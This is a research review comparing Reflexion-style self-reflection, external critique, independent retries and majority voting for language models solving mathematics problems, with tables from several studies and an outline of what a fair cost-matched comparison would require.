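*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tested memory on real Python bugs. The agent repaired the bug in 29.8% of retries without memory, 37.2% with a reflection and 39.2% with the full record of its failure. Memory may have helped, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results show no sign of entrenchment, and the full record seems to have been at least as useful as the reflection.

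### Repeating the same kind of mistake

When a model makes the same kind of mistake after reflecting, the reflection may seem to have failed to correct the mistake or even to have reinforced it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, measured how often models repeat mistakes in this way. They asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

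The models had to write original puzzles rather than solve them. Only 59 of their 256 first attempts met the rules. They then rewrote the failed puzzles using keywords, instructions or an explanation they had generated while reflecting, or tried again without these. The average share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44%.

When a rewritten puzzle also failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before in 85.4% of cases. Some repetition is inevitable when a few kinds of failure are very common. Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the failures at random and estimated that chance alone would produce 74.7%, about 11 points less.

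The breakdown by method suggests that written reflections didn't cause the repeated mistakes, because the models repeated their mistakes at least as often without them. After a plain retry, 88.8% of the failures were of the same kind as before, compared with 83.6% to 84.7% after the three kinds of reflection. Plain retrying also improved results on the puzzles about as much as two of the three kinds of reflection, while the third, explanations, did somewhat better.

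These results don't transfer directly to mathematics. Writing a puzzle is an open-ended task with many acceptable answers, and the judges were language models whose decisions agreed only moderately with human ones. A new attempt at a mathematics problem can also repeat the same misconception in a different form, which broad categories of failure would miss.

### Wrong mathematical answers that resist correction

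There is plenty of evidence that models struggle to correct wrong mathematical answers, but much of it doesn't show whether the earlier text misled them or they lacked the ability to solve the problem. In *EDGE-GRPO*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) kept only the problems each model had answered wrongly. They added a short prompt after the wrong solution, such as "Wait!" or "Something is wrong here", and let the model continue. Most models reached the right answer less than 5% of the time. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did better but stayed below 10%.

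This test selects the hardest problems for each model. In the invented example above, fresh attempts would solve 20.5% of the problems that the model had failed once, so a rate below 5% after reflection would suggest harm. If nearly all the failures came from the harder group, fresh attempts would solve about 5%, and reflection would have made no difference. Zhang and colleagues report no fresh attempts on the same failures, so their result fits both explanations. The prompts also asked only for another look, without an analysis of the mistake, and a Reflexion reflection should contain much more than that.

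They also found that solutions containing spontaneous checks were less accurate than the rest. That comparison has the same weakness, because a model may check itself more often on hard problems. But after a small model was fine-tuned on 1,000 long worked solutions, some with reflections, its solutions with checks were about as accurate as its solutions overall. This suggests that the lower accuracy was partly due to how the model checked its work.

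A more revealing test is to give the model excellent feedback and see whether it still fails. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this on AIME 2024, MATH500, multiplication and several sets of general questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer (and a full solution, where one existed) and explained what to fix. Software removed the final answer from this feedback. The model under test then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and their feedback in its prompt.

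Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with detailed feedback and about 47% when it was told only that its answers were wrong, so it could solve the extra problems with enough help. Similarly, models in the Critique-GRPO experiments recovered far more often after a critique than after the word "incorrect".

All the models stopped improving before they reached the level Jiang and colleagues expected of models that used all the correct feedback. On AIME, even the best fell 15% to 25% short. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

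The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the failures that remained after ten rounds. For both versions of Claude 3.7, o4-mini attributed every remaining AIME failure to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it. Human readers agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications in a sample from several tasks.

The classification had no separate category for lack of ability, so a model that tried to follow good advice but couldn't carry out the algebra would count as resistant, even though the term suggests stubbornness. In one multiplication task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds. They may have been unable to do it, but the feedback was also less reliable on this task.

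Other results suggest that models do persist in their errors. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Even by guessing, a model that never repeated an answer would get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt.

Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent this repetition by sampling 25 new answers in each round and discarding any that the model had already given. Scores rose on both multiple-choice and open questions, though not as high as expected. Some of the rise on multiple-choice questions must come from eliminating options, but elimination can lead to the right answer on an open question only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Part of the persistent failure therefore came from repeating old answers.

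Persistent failure showed no clear link to the model's initial confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions were probably not impossible, but each model may have had its own gaps in ability.

### Mathematics with and without the failed attempt

Two groups ran controlled comparisons on mathematics, but they mainly tested the effect of a failed solution in the prompt rather than a stored reflection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose competition problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which excludes problems too hard for all of them. Each model tested attempted the problems from scratch, and then again with a prompt that included a wrong solution from one of those open models and an instruction to verify it first.

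The table shows some of the results on 13 problems from AIME 2025 and 21 from HMMT 2025, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. Every figure is an average over 16 solutions per problem.

| Model | AIME 2025, from scratch | With a wrong solution | HMMT 2025, from scratch | With a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
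| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 42.3% | 34.2% |

The problems were the same in both conditions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy, while the strongest models lost little or nothing. These models date from 2025, and the effect may be even smaller in current ones.

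An answer key wouldn't necessarily remove the effect, because accuracy still dropped substantially on most of the tests when the prompt said the solution was wrong and warned against copying it. Cheng and colleagues examined what the models took from the wrong solution using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each answer as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. New answers were closer in structure to the wrong answer in the prompt than answers written from scratch were, even when the prompt labeled that answer as wrong.

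Training GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a solution once it found an error and start afresh reduced the problem. On ten AIME 2024 problems, its accuracy with a wrong solution in the prompt rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. Before this training, it scored 51.9% when it solved the problems from scratch. However, the training also made it worse at using a correct solution.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested two models on their own failures, using formal proofs that Lean could check. They gave each model four new attempts per prompt on difficult problems from MiniF2F, a collection of formal competition problems. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, with its long reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in proofs.

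| What the prompt added to the problem | Solved by Qwen, of 167 | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and news of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with Lean's error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
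| The same, with a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Showing each model its failed proof, as well as telling it that the proof had failed, cut the number of problems solved by about half for Qwen and by more for DeepSeek-Prover. A failed proof of a different theorem did no clear harm, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop. When the models could see their old proofs, DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its proof exactly in 60.8% of attempts and Qwen did so in 16.6%.

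For Qwen, though, most of the harm came from 50 problems where the old proof used Lean 3 syntax, which the current version of Lean rejects. Seeing the old proof led the model to repeat the obsolete syntax, and Lean's error message mostly corrected this. This is a kind of entrenchment, but of a programming habit rather than a mathematical misconception. DeepSeek-Prover's losses didn't have such a simple cause.

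The effect persisted when the models had more attempts. Li and Li gave each model up to 64 attempts on 11 problems, with ten runs per problem. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs when it was shown its recent failed proofs, with or without the error messages, while independent attempts would have succeeded in 75.3%. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs with the proofs and error messages, compared with 62.8% for independent attempts, but with so few problems that difference could be due to chance. When the history contained only error messages, Qwen did about as well as it did with no history, and DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 67.3% of runs, slightly below its rate for independent attempts but within the margin of error.

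This is strong evidence that DeepSeek-Prover's repeated failures came largely from the old proofs in its prompt, since the model could usually solve the same problems without them. It also supports Reflexion's basic design, which leaves the failed solution out of the next prompt, at least when the retry is a whole new proof.

Another condition resembled Reflexion. Qwen read its failed proof and Lean's error message, wrote three to five sentences about what had gone wrong and what to do differently, and then tried again with this note instead of the failed proof. The note gave no clear advantage over independent attempts, and neither did any other kind of feedback in the experiment. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference, and it tested only one reflection per problem.

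No published experiment seems to have run the full Reflexion loop on mathematics over several trials, both with and without stored reflections. In the ReflectEvo comparison on MATH, reflecting scored half a point below plain retrying on average, but the model had only one retry, so no error could pass from one reflection to the next. A proper test would start from the same failed solutions, repeat each condition several times, and check by hand whether the model accepts the same false step in successive reflections.

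## Does critique beat Reflexion on mathematics at equal cost?

Supporters of outside critique expect its better diagnosis of errors to justify the extra computation. This is hard to check on mathematics because Reflexion usually appears only as a baseline in papers about other methods. The results also vary widely. Reflexion raised accuracy on AIME problems by 10 to 19 percentage points in one study but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 19 points in another. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers ran Reflexion.

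### Competition problems with an answer key

Zhu and colleagues ran Reflexion on three reasoning models, two of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared it with several other methods, including a majority vote among four solutions and their own method, GUARD. GUARD tracks how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the uncertainty jumps at the start of a step, it generates three short continuations, one beginning with "Wait" and another with "Let me reconsider", and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty. Near the token limit, it makes the model stop reconsidering and answer.

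| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Tokens per AIME 2024 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, one solution | 20.0% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 8,900 |
| Reflexion | 30.0% | 23.3% | 80.2% | 12,800 |
| Vote | 30.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 35,000 |
| GUARD | 33.3% | 26.7% | 81.2% | 9,400 |
| 7 billion parameters, one solution | 33.3% | 26.7% | 87.5% | 8,400 |
| Reflexion | 52.2% | 36.7% | 92.6% | 11,900 |
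| Vote | 36.7% | 30.0% | 91.2% | 31,500 |
| GUARD | 60.0% | 36.7% | 90.6% | 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B, one solution | 53.3% | 36.7% | 92.4% | 8,700 |
| Reflexion | 63.3% | 50.0% | 95.2% | 12,800 |
| Vote | 55.6% | 36.7% | 92.4% | 32,400 |
| GUARD | 76.7% | 53.3% | 93.0% | 9,200 |

With Reflexion, the smallest model solved 6 of the 50 AIME problems it had failed, which raised its score by 10 points on each exam. But Reflexion used the answer key to decide when to reflect, and neither the vote nor GUARD used the key. The vote solved 15 of the 60 problems, one fewer than Reflexion, and used far more tokens. Plain retries with the key might have solved as many as Reflexion, but the study didn't include them.

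The vote may also have been weaker than it should have been. The general settings specify a temperature of zero, at which a model writes nearly the same solution every time, and the description of the vote gives no other temperature. If the vote used it too, its four solutions were nearly identical. This would fit the results for QwQ-32B, where the vote scored exactly the same as a single solution on AIME 2025 and MATH500.

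The limit of 10,000 tokens per attempt is also a problem. Single solutions on AIME averaged 8,000 to 8,900 tokens, so many probably reached the limit before finishing. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, whereas *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* and *Reflective Recovery* report 55.6% and 53.0% for single attempts by the same model. Reflexion raised the score to 52.2%, which is about what those two papers report without reflection. Some of Reflexion's gain may therefore come from giving the model a second chance to finish.

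GUARD's results suggest the same thing. When Zhu and colleagues removed the rule that forces an answer near the limit, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 60.0% to 36.7%.

The description of the Reflexion baseline doesn't give the number of trials, but the token counts suggest there were few. If the first trial used as many tokens as a single solution, the smallest model generated only about 4,900 more tokens per failed AIME 2024 problem, fewer than another solution usually takes. The counts also exclude prompt tokens, although Reflexion has to process each failed solution again as input.

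A separate analysis in the paper supports part of the case for entrenchment. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked invalid steps in the smallest model's solutions to AIME and AMC problems. More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid came in the first 30% of a solution. The model then usually wrote many more steps that followed sensibly from the false one. These extra steps lengthen the solution, which makes the errors look earlier than they are. An error at step 20 comes 20% of the way through a 100-step solution, but it would be halfway through a correct solution of 40 steps.

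In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one new continuation from the last valid step reached the right answer. So an early error can spoil a solution that the model was able to complete. But Zhu and colleagues analyzed errors within one attempt and didn't examine whether Reflexion's notes carried those errors into the next.

### Conflicting results in CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark for comparing correction methods. It classes a method as intrinsic if the model relies on its own knowledge, and external if it uses tools or outside sources. Reflexion appears in both groups, once without tools and once with them.

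The other intrinsic methods are Self-Refine; RCI, in which the model criticises and improves its answer; and CoVe, in which it writes and answers questions to check its draft. The external methods also include RARR and RATT, which use searches to revise answers, and CRITIC, which bases its critiques on tool results. The table shows average accuracy across nine models, on about 100 problems from each benchmark.

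| Method | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 86.5% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| One solution, prompted to think step by step | 92.0% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| RCI | 87.0% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| CoVe | 92.2% | 71.1% | 79.3% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 69.5% | 81.8% |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Reflexion with tools | 89.9% | 68.2% | 81.4% |
| RARR | 88.9% | 66.8% | 82.8% |
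| RATT | 88.1% | 68.1% | 80.7% |

Without tools, Reflexion lowered the accuracy of every model on all of these benchmarks. Tie and colleagues suggest that Reflexion was designed for external tools and that, without them, weaker models get "stuck" on wrong outputs. This explanation doesn't fit the results for individual models well. DeepSeek-V3 had the best initial score on MATH but the largest drop, 20.6 points. On GSM8K it lost 25.2 points, while GPT-3.5 lost only 6.4. Shinn and colleagues also ran some of their original reasoning experiments without tools.

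The prompts may be a simpler explanation. The Reflexion prompts in the paper are for answering questions with Wikipedia, and they allow the model only to search for an article, look up a keyword or submit an answer. One problem from AQUA is to find how many more passengers a company needs to cover the $5,000 charter of a plane at $200 a ticket, when 12 people have signed up. The model correctly divided 5,000 by 200 and subtracted 12, but the software rejected two of its steps as invalid actions before the model submitted 13. A model could easily use up its allowed steps this way even if it understood the mathematics.

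In the same example, the software marked 13 as correct for the model. If every run used the answer key like this, reflection couldn't have turned any right answers into wrong ones, and the drop must have come from worse attempts under the Reflexion prompt. If the runs without tools had no key, revisions could also have caused the drop. Tie and colleagues measured how often CoVe and RARR corrected wrong answers and broke right ones, but they didn't measure this for Reflexion, so their results can't show which cause was responsible.

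In the paper's cost analysis, on 150 MATH problems, Reflexion without tools scored 72.8%, compared with 68.5% for one solution. This reverses the main result. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the reversal, since none of the nine models improved on MATH in the detailed results.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH | Calls to the model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 68.5% | 1.0 | 791 |
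| CoVe | 75.0% | 1.0 | 2,019 |
| Reflexion without tools | 72.8% | 3.5 | 1,460 |
| Reflexion with tools | 74.5% | 4.0 | 1,712 |
| RARR | 76.3% | 2.0 | 533 |
| RATT | 78.7% | 3.0 | 2,185 |

The token counts are also hard to interpret. RARR revises an existing solution, yet it used fewer tokens than a single solution, so its count probably excludes the tokens used to write the original. The analysis includes neither majority voting nor independent retries. CorrectBench is therefore poor evidence either that Reflexion harms mathematical reasoning or that critique gives better results for the same number of tokens.

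### Reflection, critique and voting with similar numbers of calls

*Instruct-of-Reflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful comparison because the methods it tested used similar numbers of model calls. In the paper's own method, IoRT, a model solves a problem and then revises its solution. If the two answers differ, an instructor model picks the better one. If they agree, the instructor either accepts the answer or has the model produce a new solution.

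Their baselines include Self-Reflection, for which they cite the Reflexion paper. It had no answer key to keep it from changing right answers, and its scores sometimes fell below those of a single solution. The table shows the results when the models solved problems by writing programs. The last column gives the average score for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2 over both benchmarks.

| Method | Calls | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, GPT-4 | SVAMP, GPT-3.5 | SVAMP, GPT-4 | Average of all five models |
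|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 1 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 82.9% | 93.4% | 62.9% |
| Self-Reflection | 9 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 82.5% | 90.1% | 59.2% |
| CRITIC | 9 | 77.3% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 93.9% | 60.3% |
| Vote among eight programs | 8 | 83.7% | 94.4% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 66.3% |
| IoRT | 7.3 | 84.6% | 95.4% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 67.8% |

CRITIC directly tests tool-based critique, since it gives the model the results of running the program the model wrote. With the same number of calls, it scored about one point higher than Self-Reflection on average. But the vote scored six points higher than CRITIC with one fewer call. On these problems, writing more solutions was a much better use of calls than repeatedly examining one.

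IoRT scored 1.5 points higher than the vote on average. Part of that gain may come from a stronger model's help, because GPT-3.5 served as the instructor even when Llama 2 solved the problems. IoRT also supplies general advice on how to approach each problem. With similar advice and only two calls, GPT-3.5 scored 84.0% on GSM8K, almost as high as with the full IoRT method.

The calls may also have differed in length. Liu and colleagues report token counts only for a common-sense benchmark, where Self-Reflection used 5,944 tokens per question and an eight-way vote used 4,145. If the difference was similar on mathematics, the vote's advantage would be even larger at equal token use.

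*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports token counts on mathematics problems. In MARS, an author model writes a solution and reviewers assess it separately. A meta-reviewer then merges their comments and, if it rejects the solution, tells the author model what to fix. The paper cites Reflexion for its self-reflection baseline, but in that baseline the model only reviews and revises its own answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over three runs of 100 problems each, with tokens per problem in brackets.

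| Model | One solution | Self-reflection | Vote | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73.3% (262) | 67.0% (577) | 77.0% (1,045) | 75.7% (2,508) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.0% (384) | 92.3% (894) | 97.0% (1,548) | 98.0% (3,389) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.0% (381) | 53.7% (826) | 67.0% (1,536) | 69.0% (4,994) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 86.3% (373) | 86.0% (817) | 87.0% (1,517) | 90.3% (3,515) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.0% (335) | 97.3% (777) | 97.3% (1,410) | 97.7% (3,313) |

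MARS did better than self-reflection with every model, but it used about four to six times as many tokens. Its advantage over the vote was much smaller, at most 3.3 points, and with GPT-3.5 it scored lower. MARS also used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. Judging by its token use, the vote counted only about four solutions, and with as many tokens as MARS it could have counted at least eight.

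One example shows what the reviewers can contribute. A problem says that the first of four dogs weighs 10 pounds and asks for the weight of the last. The author correctly worked out that the last dog weighs 22 times as much as the first, but then set the last dog's weight to 10 pounds. One reviewer pointed out that this contradicted the problem, and the author corrected its answer to 220. A reflection could have included the same diagnosis, and a fresh solution might have avoided the mistake.

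Wang and colleagues also gave the reviewers personas, such as a conservative or an aggressive reviewer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.7 to 3.0 points, depending on the model. They think aggressive reviewers criticised correct solutions too readily.

### Did anyone test the explanation?

These papers suggest several reasons for Reflexion's low scores that resemble entrenchment. Tie and colleagues describe models getting stuck, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models stick to their first answers. Neither paper tests whether a stored reflection preserved the error. Ozer and colleagues give the clearest explanation, based on logs of repeated misconceptions, but those logs came from question answering and code.

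Liu and colleagues examined repeated mistakes on GSM8K. They called runs that kept returning the same wrong answer "stubborn" and runs that moved between right and wrong answers "drift". However, these runs used ordinary self-correction or CRITIC, neither of which has Reflexion-style memory.

An experiment with IoRT gives indirect evidence against stubbornness as the main problem. When the instructor could only choose between the old and revised solutions, and never order a fresh one, GPT-3.5 scored 84.4% on GSM8K, compared with 84.6% for the full method, and slightly higher than the full method on SVAMP. When IoRT instead accepted every revision, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 80.6%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting bad revisions rather than escaping repeated errors. However, the version without fresh solutions used about twice as many calls, which may have partly compensated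 for their absence.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use the same base model to solve the problems under every method. If a stronger model writes the critiques, there should be another condition in which it writes the reflections, to separate the effect of critique from the effect of a better model.

The same evaluator also has to judge both methods' answers, because an outside signal can change how much a method gains. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that in *Self-Refine*, GPT-4 improved on mathematics only from 92.9% to 93.1% without such a signal, and GPT-3.5 didn't improve at all. The gains rose to about 5% when an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong.

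Suppose a model makes seven independent attempts at a problem, each with a 60% chance of being right. A method that checks the attempts against an answer key will find a right answer 99.8% of the time. A majority vote will return the right answer only 71% of the time if all the wrong attempts give the same answer. The method with the key can therefore look far better than the vote even if its feedback is useless.

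The methods should also have equal token budgets, including the tokens that each model reads. Comparing equal numbers of solutions doesn't guarantee this. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports large gains from revising solutions before a vote, but acknowledges that its main comparison fixes the number of initial samples, not the total computation. *ThinkTwice* (2026) partly addresses this problem by limiting its Reflexion-style baseline to one retry, which takes about as much computation as a single revision.

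Finally, a comparison needs controls without feedback: independent retries when there is an answer key, and majority voting when there isn't.

Here is a small example with an answer key and a budget of 7,000 tokens per problem. A solution costs 1,000 tokens, a reflection adds 200, and a group of critics with a judge adds 1,000. A fresh solution is right 20% of the time. If $p$ is that probability, $s$ the cost of a solution and $f$ the cost of feedback, then a trial with feedback costs as much as $(s+f)/s$ plain retries. To match those retries, it has to succeed with probability

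$$r = 1-(1-p)^{(s+f)/s}$$

| Method | Trials within the budget | Success rate needed in each later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Independent retries | 7 | 20.0% |
| Reflexion | 6 | 23.5% |
| Several critics | 4 | 36.0% |

At these rates, all three methods solve 79% of the problems. If reflections have no effect and critiques raise the success rate of later trials from 20% to 30%, critique solves 73% of the problems in four trials and Reflexion solves 59%. With 7,000 tokens each, independent retries solve the most problems, followed by Reflexion at 74% and critique, still at 73%. Critique's higher success rate doesn't quite make up for having two fewer trials than Reflexion.

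Critique can match plain retries more easily on problems where the model has a persistent misconception. If a fresh solution is right only 1% of the time, critics need to raise this to 2%, which even an occasional correct diagnosis could achieve. A benchmark average can hide this benefit, so a fair test should also include separate results for problems that the model rarely solves on its own.

### How the published comparisons measure up

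None of these four comparisons meets all the conditions.

| Comparison | Same model throughout | Same evaluator | Similar cost | Voting | Independent retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | Yes | No, only Reflexion used the key | No | Four solutions | No |
| CorrectBench | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| IoRT | Only with GPT-3.5 | Yes, without a key | Similar calls | Eight solutions | No |
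| MARS | Yes | Yes, without a key | No | About four solutions | No |

IoRT's results with GPT-3.5 come closest to answering this. CRITIC's tool-based critique beat Self-Reflection by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on SVAMP with the same number of calls, but the vote beat both. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Self-Contrast usually beat a vote of similar cost, by up to 4.7 points. Both comparisons used old models and reflection without an answer key, so they are weak evidence about the full Reflexion loop.

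Changing only the evaluator can also reverse the ranking. When Liu and colleagues used the answer key to ignore harmful revisions, ordinary reflection with GPT-3.5 scored 1.6 points higher than IoRT, which did not use the key.

Li and Li's Lean experiment controlled better for an answer key, because it compared feedback with the same number of independent attempts, but it didn't include critics. In the LogiQA experiment in *ReflectEvo*, Li and colleagues kept the model and the number of attempts fixed and changed only who wrote the reflection. That design would suit mathematics well, with a critic as strong as the solver, several trials per problem and equal token budgets.
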